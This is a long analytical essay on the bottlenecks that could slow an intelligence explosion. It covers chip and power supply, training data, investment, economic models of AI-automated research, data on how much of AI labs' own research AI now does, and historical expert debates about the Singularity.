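Industry leaders disagree about whether they are short of chips or power. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company could end up with chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to put them in. Two months later C. C. Wei, who runs the chipmaker TSMC, said that a major customer had told him it had enough power and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Both could be right, because which one a company lacks depends on which it secured first.

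The argument that power can be bought is stronger for the next two years or so, because power is a small part of the total cost and the largest site has doubled in capacity every ten months despite the queues. The argument is weaker for 2030. Ostrovsky reports that, on the present trend, US AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by then, compared with the average of 120 gigawatts that all of US industry used in 2025. Epoch AI's central calculation in 2024 allowed for only about 30 gigawatts. Buyers can pay for a place near the front of a queue for turbines, but this doesn't quickly increase how many turbines the world makes.

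### Chip factories

Making advanced chips depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells machines for printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to print circuits on wafers, silicon discs 30 centimetres across. One wafer has room for about 60 processors as large as an H100, some of which will be faulty. In the last main step, called advanced packaging, TSMC or another company joins the processors to stacks of fast memory.

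In 2024 Epoch AI expected packaging and memory, not wafers, to limit the supply of AI chips. The two million H100s forecast for that year would use only about 5 per cent of the capacity of the production lines that make them. TSMC planned to increase its packaging capacity in 2024 from about 15,000 wafers a month to about 35,000. Memory makers have since sold out their production, and AI chips use a growing share of TSMC's most advanced wafers.

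Wafer factories take longer to build. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, the cost of 28 of the factories Bostrom described. Much of that spending won't result in chips until 2028 or later.

Supply has nonetheless grown about as fast as Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that customers had received the equivalent of about 15 million H100s by late 2025. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, it will reach about 590 million by the end of 2029. The 2024 study assumed that one developer could use 26 per cent of the world's chips for a single training run, which would be about 150 million H100 equivalents.

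That share now looks too high. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025, for all purposes. Epoch AI also estimates that AI's power use is split about equally between training, experiments and serving customers. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the world's chips in 2029 and uses a third of them for one training run. That run would have about 20 million chips, which the study suggests is just enough for 2 × 10²⁹ operations.

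In China, chips are scarcer than power. The country has added generating capacity much faster than the United States, but export controls keep ASML's most advanced machines and Nvidia's best chips out. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### Training data

Bostrom thought a learning machine would need a rich flow of sensory information, which he said cameras, microphones and touch sensors could easily provide. AI developers instead used text people had already written, which is in limited supply.

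The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion once duplicates are removed, with a range from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion depending on what one includes. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann's team found, the best number of parameters is about a twentieth of the number of tokens. Using the whole indexed web would therefore take:

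6 × (25 × 10¹² parameters) × (500 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ operations

With fourfold growth, developers would reach that size around 2029. In a separate 2024 paper, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032. Training sets have kept growing since. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba said it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens.

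Repeating text delays the shortage of training data. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using new text, but further repetition helps less and less. Filtering makes the shortage worse, because much of the web is of little use for training. For FineWeb, a widely used public collection, filtering removed about 85 per cent of the original tokens.

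Synthetic data, which AI models write themselves, could extend the supply much further. Epoch AI estimates that relying on it would roughly double the computing needed. Suppose the new model has N parameters and needs D tokens. A model trained with a tenth of the computing, and so with about N ÷ 3.2 parameters, writes them. To make the text good enough, it reasons step by step and uses ten times as many tokens as it would otherwise. Each token takes two operations per parameter, so the writing costs:

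2 × (N ÷ 3.2) × 10D ≈ 6ND

Training the new model takes another 6ND floating-point operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If available compute grows fourfold a year, doubling the compute required delays training by only six months.

The evidence for synthetic data is mixed. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of models is trained on the output of the last, the models gradually lose the rarer kinds of content and then become incoherent. Another group found that this doesn't happen if developers keep the original human text in the training data. Rewriting human text seems to help. In a test for Kimi K2, Moonshot AI had a model rephrase a set of factual texts ten times, then trained a model once on all ten versions. That model answered about 29 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 24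 per cent for a model trained ten times on the original texts.

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check has stronger evidence behind it, including most of the recent gains in mathematics and coding. It needs no additional web text, but it uses a lot of computing for each piece of information. A model gets feedback on every token when it predicts text, but at most one bit when it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a program marks only the final answer right or wrong.

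Epoch AI estimates that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that is about 440 trillion tokens, almost as many as in the web's text. The rate of 22 is very uncertain, since published methods give rates from 2 to 290. No one knows how much images and video improve a model's reasoning. They are more likely to help with robotics and with using a computer screen.

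A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop growth before 2030. Of the limits Epoch AI examined, it is the easiest for developers to work around by spending more on computing. The shortage will mainly affect subjects where people have written little and no program can check the answers.

### Money

Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in capital projects in 2025, mostly for data centres, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75 per cent in 2026, to over $700 billion. AI developers' own spending is rising even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI.

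The technology companies can no longer pay for this out of income alone. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in August, from a study of Anthropic, that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) supports that view for now, finding that customers' demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

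Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes growth to 2030 as feasible, but lists a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. If the five companies' spending kept rising by 75 per cent a year, it would exceed $6.5 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. Investors would recover that money only if AI did a large part of the work that people now do.

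A machine for a single training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which companies that together spend $700 billion a year could afford. Another five years of fourfold annual growth would be unaffordable. Training compute would rise about 1,000-fold by 2035, while at the present rate of chip improvement the cost of each operation would fall by less than a factor of four. If the 2030 machine cost $300 billion, the 2035 machine would cost about $80 trillion, more than half of the world's current annual output. The levelling off that Bostrom expected would therefore have to come by the early 2030s, unless AI had already made the world economy many times larger.

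## Whether one field can make up for a shortage in another

If spending on computing levels off in the early 2030s, AI can keep improving at its present pace only if something else makes up for the missing chips. Developers already replace some scarce inputs with others, such as when they run short of text and use extra computing to generate synthetic data. Other shortages can't be offset this way. For example, a faster processor doesn't speed up a language model when the limit is how fast it can read data from memory.

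For the Singularity, the most important question is whether research by AI can make up for a shortage of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress could slow down even if AI systems did all the research on AI, either because each improvement is harder to find than the last or because the research needs something that more researchers can't supply. So machines able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, although Good assumed they would. Such an explosion requires progress to keep speeding up even if nobody adds more people or chips.

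### Kurzweil's feedback loop

In Kurzweil's model of 2001, the computing power that a fixed sum buys is proportional to knowledge (V = aW), and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power (dW/dt = bV). The solution is:

W = W₀ × e^(abt)

Knowledge and computing power therefore double every ln 2 ÷ ab years, for ever. Kurzweil then let spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, as N₀ × e^(ct). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use, N × V, so dW/dt = abNW and:

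W = W₀ × e^((abN₀/c) × (e^(ct) − 1))

This is a true double exponential, because the growth rate, abN, itself rises by the same percentage every year. But Kurzweil wrote down a different result, in which the Cs are constants:

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

Multiplying the exponents simplifies his formula to Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), the exponential of t². Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If spending doubles every decade, the growth rate in year 40 is eight times the rate in year 10 under his equation, but only four times under his formula. The slip doesn't affect his forecasts, which he took from the curve he fitted to real machines.

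That curve also provides a test of the model's equation, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to spending. On the curve, the growth rate rose only 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, while spending on computing grew far more. Much of the extra money seems to have gone into keeping progress from slowing.

The model's equation dW/dt = bV wrongly assumes that ideas never get harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

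Kurzweil thought that his other assumption, V = aW, erred in the opposite direction, because the effects of separate inventions multiply. A circuit that runs twice as fast and a design that does twice as much in each cycle make a computer four times as powerful. Kurzweil's steady exponential requires this effect to exactly offset the rising difficulty of research. Growth speeds up if the effect is stronger than that and slows down if it is weaker.

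### When software can speed up its own improvement

Economists now use a more general equation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives it in this form:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, measured by how much it gets out of a given amount of computing. I is research effort, and θ is a constant. λ is usually below 1, because doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress if they sometimes duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

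Once AI does the research, better software also means more researchers, since the same chips can run more copies. If effort rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up only if the ratio λ/β is above 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, growth is a steady exponential, as in Kurzweil's model, and if it is below 1, growth gradually slows.

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, uses 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β, a ratio of 1.25. Each doubling of A then takes about 5 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take less than 19 times as long as the first. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, though real software would reach some limit first. If λ were 0.24, the ratio would be 0.75 and each doubling would take about 6 per cent longer than the one before.

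Whether growth explodes or fades depends partly on the form of the equation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers a version in which ideas don't get harder to find but the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. If AI supplied researchers in proportion to A, that version would give Kurzweil's double exponential without any increase in spending. Growth would keep accelerating but would not become infinite in a finite time.

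### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from history. When progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that AI models become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading developers grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the natural logarithms of these factors gives 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.07.

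He also collects earlier estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision in 2025. Also in 2025, Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, all linked to Forethought, published two more estimates.

| Estimate | What it is based on | Central ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
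| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models, mainly in use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates from Ho and Whitfill's ratios that if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. Chan and Winter's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jack Clark.

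Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1, and the result depends heavily on how one measures both quantities. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's informal guess for all training, Tadepalli's ratio would be 2.7. If experiments counted for half of research effort and the computing behind them tripled every year, the ratio would fall to about 0.94. It is hard to separate the contributions of researchers and computing in historical data, because AI companies increased both at once.

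### Computing as a second input

Researchers on AI need computing as well as ideas, since they have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research labour, L, and computing for research, K, like this:

effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight of computing, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing. When it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling. The formula breaks down at exactly 1, where effort is K^γ × L^(1−γ) instead.

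Suppose that labour and computing have equal weights, and that research labour rises while computing for research stays fixed:

| Elasticity | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 32 times | None |
| 2.58 | 35 times | 330 times | None |

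A thousandfold rise in the number of researchers is plausible. Chan's team calculates that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI with their abilities needed no more computing power than today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. At an elasticity of 0.5, the additional researchers would only double the research effort.

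The ceiling also depends on the weights. If computing had a weight of a quarter, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.8 would be 256 times instead of 16. So an elasticity slightly below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a very large speedup.

The elasticity also changes the condition for a runaway. If the elasticity is above 1, λ/β still has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, with equal weights, λ/β has to exceed 2, because only half of the effort comes from labour. None of the central estimates is that high. If the elasticity is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

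### What the estimates of the elasticity are worth

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs should increase computing per employee by σ per cent. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that labour and computing replaced each other easily.

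They then allowed for the growth of AI models. Researchers may need large experiments to learn about large models, so the number of near-full-size experiments a company can afford may be what matters. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

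The same 27 yearly observations produced two very different answers, so the data can't settle the question. The figures for research computing are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort their second estimate. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs, though the two sources may have classified some of the computing differently.

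The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Companies chose their staff and computing together, in response to the same opportunities, so price changes may not have caused the changes in the mix of staff and computing. Cunningham's team calls the findings inconclusive. The most direct test would be for AI companies to give teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham's team suggests cheaper methods, such as asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers or twice the computing.

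For now, the case that one field can easily make up for a shortage in another depends on how well researchers can choose and design experiments. Better researchers waste fewer experiments and can use scaling laws to learn about large models from small ones. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considered limited computing for experiments, the need for human help and the rising difficulty of research, and judged that none of them seemed enough to definitively slow an intelligence explosion.

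The case against starts from the finding by Gundlach's team that the most valuable improvements in algorithms show their full benefit only in large models. Cunningham's team illustrates the danger with an extreme example, in which T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T is 1,000, improving the software from 1 to 1,000 makes the system 1,000 times as capable, but further improvement adds nothing without more computing. The limit may be less severe in practice, because developers had little reason to look for methods that work without more computing while they were getting more of it every year.

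An elasticity near zero seems too pessimistic, since developers do learn something about large models from small experiments. But 2.58 is hard to believe if the number of researchers grows a thousandfold, because most of them would have no chips to test their ideas on. If the true figure is somewhat below 1, AI researchers could speed up progress several times over before having to wait for more computing power.

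### Work that AI can't do

Human work is a third input. Economic models often assume that enough weak researchers are equal to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer-science students would then be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of improvement in AI. Its capability is the share of the tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency is how much of those tasks it gets done with a given amount of computing.

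His model requires both AI capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but the work still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks but has to divide the same computing power among them.

He measures capability by the length of the tasks AI can complete, using METR's data. With his central values, each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. Capability then improves about 3.5 times as fast as a runaway requires, while efficiency only just meets the requirement, with a ratio of 1.07. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, capability and efficiency both met the requirement in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. He warns against treating this figure as a probability. The model also leaves out the computing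 needed for experiments and training, so the true odds are likely to be lower than it implies.

Choosing between ideas may be among the last tasks to remain with people. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics often expected that coming up with research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out. Two interviewees thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. If they are right, a shortage of human judgement makes the shortage of experiments worse, because researchers with poor judgement have to test more ideas.

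### Explosions in software, chips and factories

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three types of intelligence explosion by what AI improves. In the narrowest, AI improves only software. In the next, it also designs better chips. In the widest, it also runs and expands the whole industrial chain that makes chips, from mines and power stations to chip factories. Each wider type removes a limit on the narrower ones, but takes longer to start.

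Chips may have even higher returns to research than software. While research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times under Moore's law. That is about 5 doublings in transistors for each doubling of research effort, far above the estimates for software. But new software can run on existing chips within hours, whereas a better chip design adds no AI researchers until a factory has made the chips.

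Two feedback loops can also sustain accelerating progress together when neither could alone. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it, which are the percentage changes in each quantity when the one before it rises by 1 per cent. In their model, progress keeps accelerating if the loops' strengths add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 could not sustain this acceleration alone, and neither could a loop with a strength of 0.5 in which better AI earns more revenue and the revenue buys more computing. Together they could, because their strengths add up to 1.1. The revenue loop already operates, since AI companies buy chips with money from customers and investors.

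This route depends on how fast people can build. Power, memory and factory space limit what the money can buy. Local opposition has begun to limit it too, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to The Economist.

Some delays would remain even if AI had plenty of chips. Chan's team notes that training runs can take three months or more. Suppose a new generation of AI takes nine months of research and three months of training. If AI made the research instantaneous, each generation would still take three months, so progress would be only four times as fast. A training run of that length would not fit the team's own scenario, in which a year's progress happens every five weeks.

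Developers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly training an existing model further, or by finding more efficient methods that shorten training runs. Nobody knows how much time this could save. Delays outside software are harder to avoid, because AI can't make cells grow or concrete set much faster through reasoning alone.

### How much AI research AI does

AI companies seem to be automating research quickly, judging by their own figures. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's claim that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also says that AI was completing 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision by August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. The company calculated this figure by sorting the work into 378 categories and weighting them by the time staff spent on each.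 It used its own models for the ratings and hasn't published the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check the result.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that AI used for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less.

Some evidence suggests that AI models' judgement is improving too. Anthropic compared Claude's choices about what to do next in a research project with its researchers' choices. Claude's were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

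The work that people still do limits how much automation can speed up the whole. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole would take 74 per cent as long, and progress would be about a third faster. Companies could gain more if AI also helped people with the remaining work. Anthropic's researchers estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

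### Whether the loop sustains itself

In the most direct test so far, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's abilities with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For a self-sustaining loop, each one-point gain has to make research productive enough to produce the next. They assumed that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually improves software by the same percentage. In Epoch AI's data, a 1 per cent increase in training compute goes with a rise of about 0.065 points, and they assumed that a 1 per cent improvement in software has the same effect. Each one-point gain therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent, since 15 × 0.065 is about 1.

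The observed gain per point was smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was doubtful. Even if AI made no difference then and Anthropic's researchers really did become four times as productive, their productivity rose by only 9 per cent per point. They would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to meet the condition. The gains reported in METR's survey imply a rise of only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

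The calculation is rough, and changing one input could reverse its result. It uses a ratio of 1 for the returns to research. Using Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models instead lowers the requirement to about 8 per cent, slightly less than the 9 per cent implied by Anthropic's survey. But this comparison combines the highest central estimate of the returns with a survey result that Cunningham's team considers very likely too high. A self-sustaining loop in 2026 is therefore possible but improbable.

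The average over 16 points also doesn't show that recent models have helped researchers much more than earlier ones did. Chan's team thinks gains from the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold, and cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Crossing the threshold might bring only a temporary spurt. AI is most useful on problems with a quick, automatic test, such as making a program run faster, and some of these gains have a low limit. Code that already uses half a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Similarly, if two stages of training each account for half the cost and AI can improve only one, even making that stage free would only halve the total. The loop would then slow until AI or people found a way to improve the other stage.

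## How experts have judged which field would hold things back

People began arguing about what would delay the Singularity long before anyone could measure how fast AI improves itself. Experts usually understand the difficulties of their own field, but they may be wrong about how much the Singularity depends on it.

### The 1998 comments on Vinge

In 1998 Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined any one claim for long. Thirteen people commented, Vinge replied, and a two-week open debate followed on a mailing list. Moravec, Drexler and Good were invited but did not comment. Nor did William Calvin and Gunther Stent, who had both studied the nervous system, so the collection contains little about brain science.

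None of the thirteen experts treated processors as the most likely obstacle. Bostrom thought that if the software proved very hard to write, the Singularity would not happen until someone worked out how to write it or found a way to upload brains. Alexander Chislenko, who worked on AI, said that if researchers could already model a small insect's intelligence, a million times more memory and speed would give them only "a lot of very fast insects".

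Hanson expected improvements to get harder to find. He wrote that computers had made engineers much more capable, but Moore's law had not sped up, because the engineers' design tasks had become harder too. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing, pointed to problems that no known kind of computer can solve efficiently. Both men found the limit in the discipline they knew best, whereas the philosopher Max More thought a superhuman mind would still need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, and that slow-moving institutions would hold it back.

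Vinge thought software was the field most likely to hold the Singularity back. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious that the Singularity couldn't happen, and thought the most likely explanation was the logarithmic limit on software that he described again in his 2005 talk. He would bet on that limit if programmers kept building systems by predictable engineering, but thought the Singularity was probably coming if they turned to less predictable methods closer to biology. In that case, he thought, people might best describe the most powerful systems as animals in ten or fifteen years.

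AlexNet succeeded fourteen years later, and nobody can fully predict what the trained systems that followed it will do. The result of Vinge's test therefore supported the Singularity, although AI drew much less on biology than he expected.

The thirteen commentators were not typical of informed opinion. Vinge noted that most people he had talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, whereas the thirteen more often doubted his claim that people would be unable to understand superhuman minds. During the mailing-list debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded MIRI, said he couldn't think of a major technologist in the relevant fields who had heard of the "strong" Singularity and preferred a softer version. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) asked whether these technologists all meant the same thing by the term and why, if so many of them agreed, he could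 find no coherent analysis in a reviewed publication.

### The technologists of 2008

For its June 2008 special report, IEEE Spectrum asked ten prominent people whether the Singularity would occur. Only three expected it within 70 years.

| Respondent | Work | Expected it within 70 years | Obstacle named | Whose field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter | Computer models of thought | No | Life and intelligence are more complex than advocates believe | Mostly his own |
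| Jeff Hawkins | Computing based on the cortex | No | Intelligence depends on experience and training; exponential growth uses up resources | His own and others' |
| Steven Pinker | Psychology | No | Processing power alone doesn't solve every problem | Unclear |
| Gordon Moore | Chips | No | Machines lack people's physical abilities | Another's |
| T. J. Rodgers | Chips | No | None | – |
| Gordon Bell | Computer design | No | He couldn't see how one stage of growth would lead to the next | Unclear |
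| Esther Dyson | Technology investment | No | None, but she was more interested in a Singularity from biology | – |
| John Casti | Computer models of complex systems | Yes | None | – |
| Eric Hahn | Software companies | Yes | None | – |
| Jim Fruchterman | Technology for social causes | Yes | None | – |

Both chipmakers in the poll doubted the Singularity, but neither named chips as the obstacle. Hofstadter and Hawkins each saw an obstacle in his own field, while Moore saw one outside his. The other answers don't fit either description, so we can't tell from the poll where experts tend to look for obstacles.

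The three respondents who studied or imitated the mind seemed more sceptical than the other seven. None of the three expected the Singularity within 70 years, while three of the others did. But if opinions were unrelated to field, all three people who expected it would still come from the other group 29 per cent of the time (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8). The magazine also picked its respondents for their prominence, so they don't represent their professions.

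In the same report's longer articles, Richard Jones found fault with forecasts about nanotechnology and Horgan with forecasts about the brain. These articles look like better evidence, but the editors had asked contributors to write about subjects they already knew. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the report's introduction, says the editors mostly chose people who had not publicly taken sides. But the introduction itself dismisses Kurzweil's claim that some people now alive will live indefinitely, saying "we all know it's wrong".

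The magazine asked another group similar questions in 2017. One respondent expected computers to match the human brain by 2029, while another thought it might take many hundreds of years (Crowder, 2017).

A common complaint is that advocates of the Singularity don't know enough biology. According to the 2008 introduction, their achievements are usually in other fields, and the biomedical engineer Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”*, says that they don't work in neuroscience. This is true of Kurzweil and Vinge, and it made Kurzweil's forecasts about brain scanning worse. But the complaint matters less for AI, which has advanced with little help from neuroscience. Specialists are good judges of when their field will produce a result, but not necessarily of whether engineers can manage without the field.

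### Separate probabilities for each field

A single predicted date for the Singularity combines many judgements, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters most. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon et al., 2009) describes a website, The Uncertain Future, that asked users for these judgements separately. Users estimated how long Moore's law would continue, how much computing it would take to model the brain, and how likely a nuclear war or similar disaster was. They also considered whether people might become intelligent enough to speed up science. For each question they drew a range of probabilities instead of choosing one answer, and the program combined these into a forecast for human-level AI.

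The designers wanted to correct people's tendency to trust a vivid story. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its own parts, although extra details can only make it less likely. If a forecast requires advances in five fields, and each advance has an independent 80 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is only 33 per cent (0.8⁵). Rayhawk and colleagues found that for many users, the scenario they had considered the main one had less than half of their total probability. They also criticised Kurzweil for giving date ranges without saying how probable they were.

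Separate questions can also show where two people disagree. If they agree about chips but not about the brain's computing power, they can stop arguing about chips. A user who knew nothing about nuclear war could adopt an expert's estimate, which the site displayed beside the question.

Dividing a forecast into parts can introduce new errors. Users could change the numbers but not the model that combined them, so any field the designers left out was missing from everyone's forecast. Multiplying probabilities also makes success look too unlikely if one field can make up for a delay in another. If each of the five fields had a substitute that worked half the time, each requirement would have a 90 per cent chance of being met, and the total would rise from 33 to 59 per cent. AI companies found such a substitute when they bought more chips instead of waiting for cheaper ones.

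### What AI researchers thought mattered most

In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked a larger group a more precise question. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked some of the respondents to imagine that one input to AI had grown more slowly over the previous decade, and to estimate how much less progress there would have been. Each of these respondents answered three of five such questions, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the results.

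| Input | Imagined change over the decade | Answers | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 64 | 50 per cent |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 59 | 50 per cent |
| Training data | Half as much effort to enlarge datasets and make them available | 71 | 40 per cent |
| Funding | Half as much | 68 | 40 per cent |
| Researchers | Half as much effort | 71 | 30 per cent |

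Computing and algorithms rank highest, but the hypothetical cuts weren't equally large. If hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, a laboratory's budget at the end of the decade would have bought only a quarter as much computing. That is two halvings, while the question about funding involved one. If each halving removed the same share of progress, one halving of computing would have reduced progress by about 29 per cent (1 − √0.5), which would put computing level with researchers at the bottom of the table.

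The five losses add up to 210 per cent. If each input had contributed separately, halving all five would have removed half of the progress, so the losses should have added up to about 50 per cent. Some of the excess comes from overlap, because funding pays for researchers and computing. The rest suggests that respondents thought the inputs depended on one another, as they would if the scarcest input limited progress. The answers therefore support the existence of a bottleneck more than they support any particular field as the bottleneck.

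The wording may also have influenced the answers. Elsewhere in the survey, the median researcher gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 40 years. When researchers were asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, the median answer was 90 years, although doing every occupation should be no harder than doing every task. AI Impacts kept almost all the questions the same when it repeated the survey in 2022. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that another team's 2019 survey isn't directly comparable because that team had changed many of the questions.

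Other surveys have given different rankings. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts what would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, some algorithmic approaches came first, followed by computing and then data. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in 2019 that most of the experts they surveyed expected unlimited computing to speed up progress by at least 50 per cent, but they didn't ask the same question about data or talent.

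In the interview *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017), a researcher at a large AI company went further, saying that hardware and data were almost the only constraints. The researcher thought that people working in the mid-1950s with the hardware and data of 2017 would have caught up within ten to twenty years. This is one person's opinion, but the success of scaling since then has made it more plausible.

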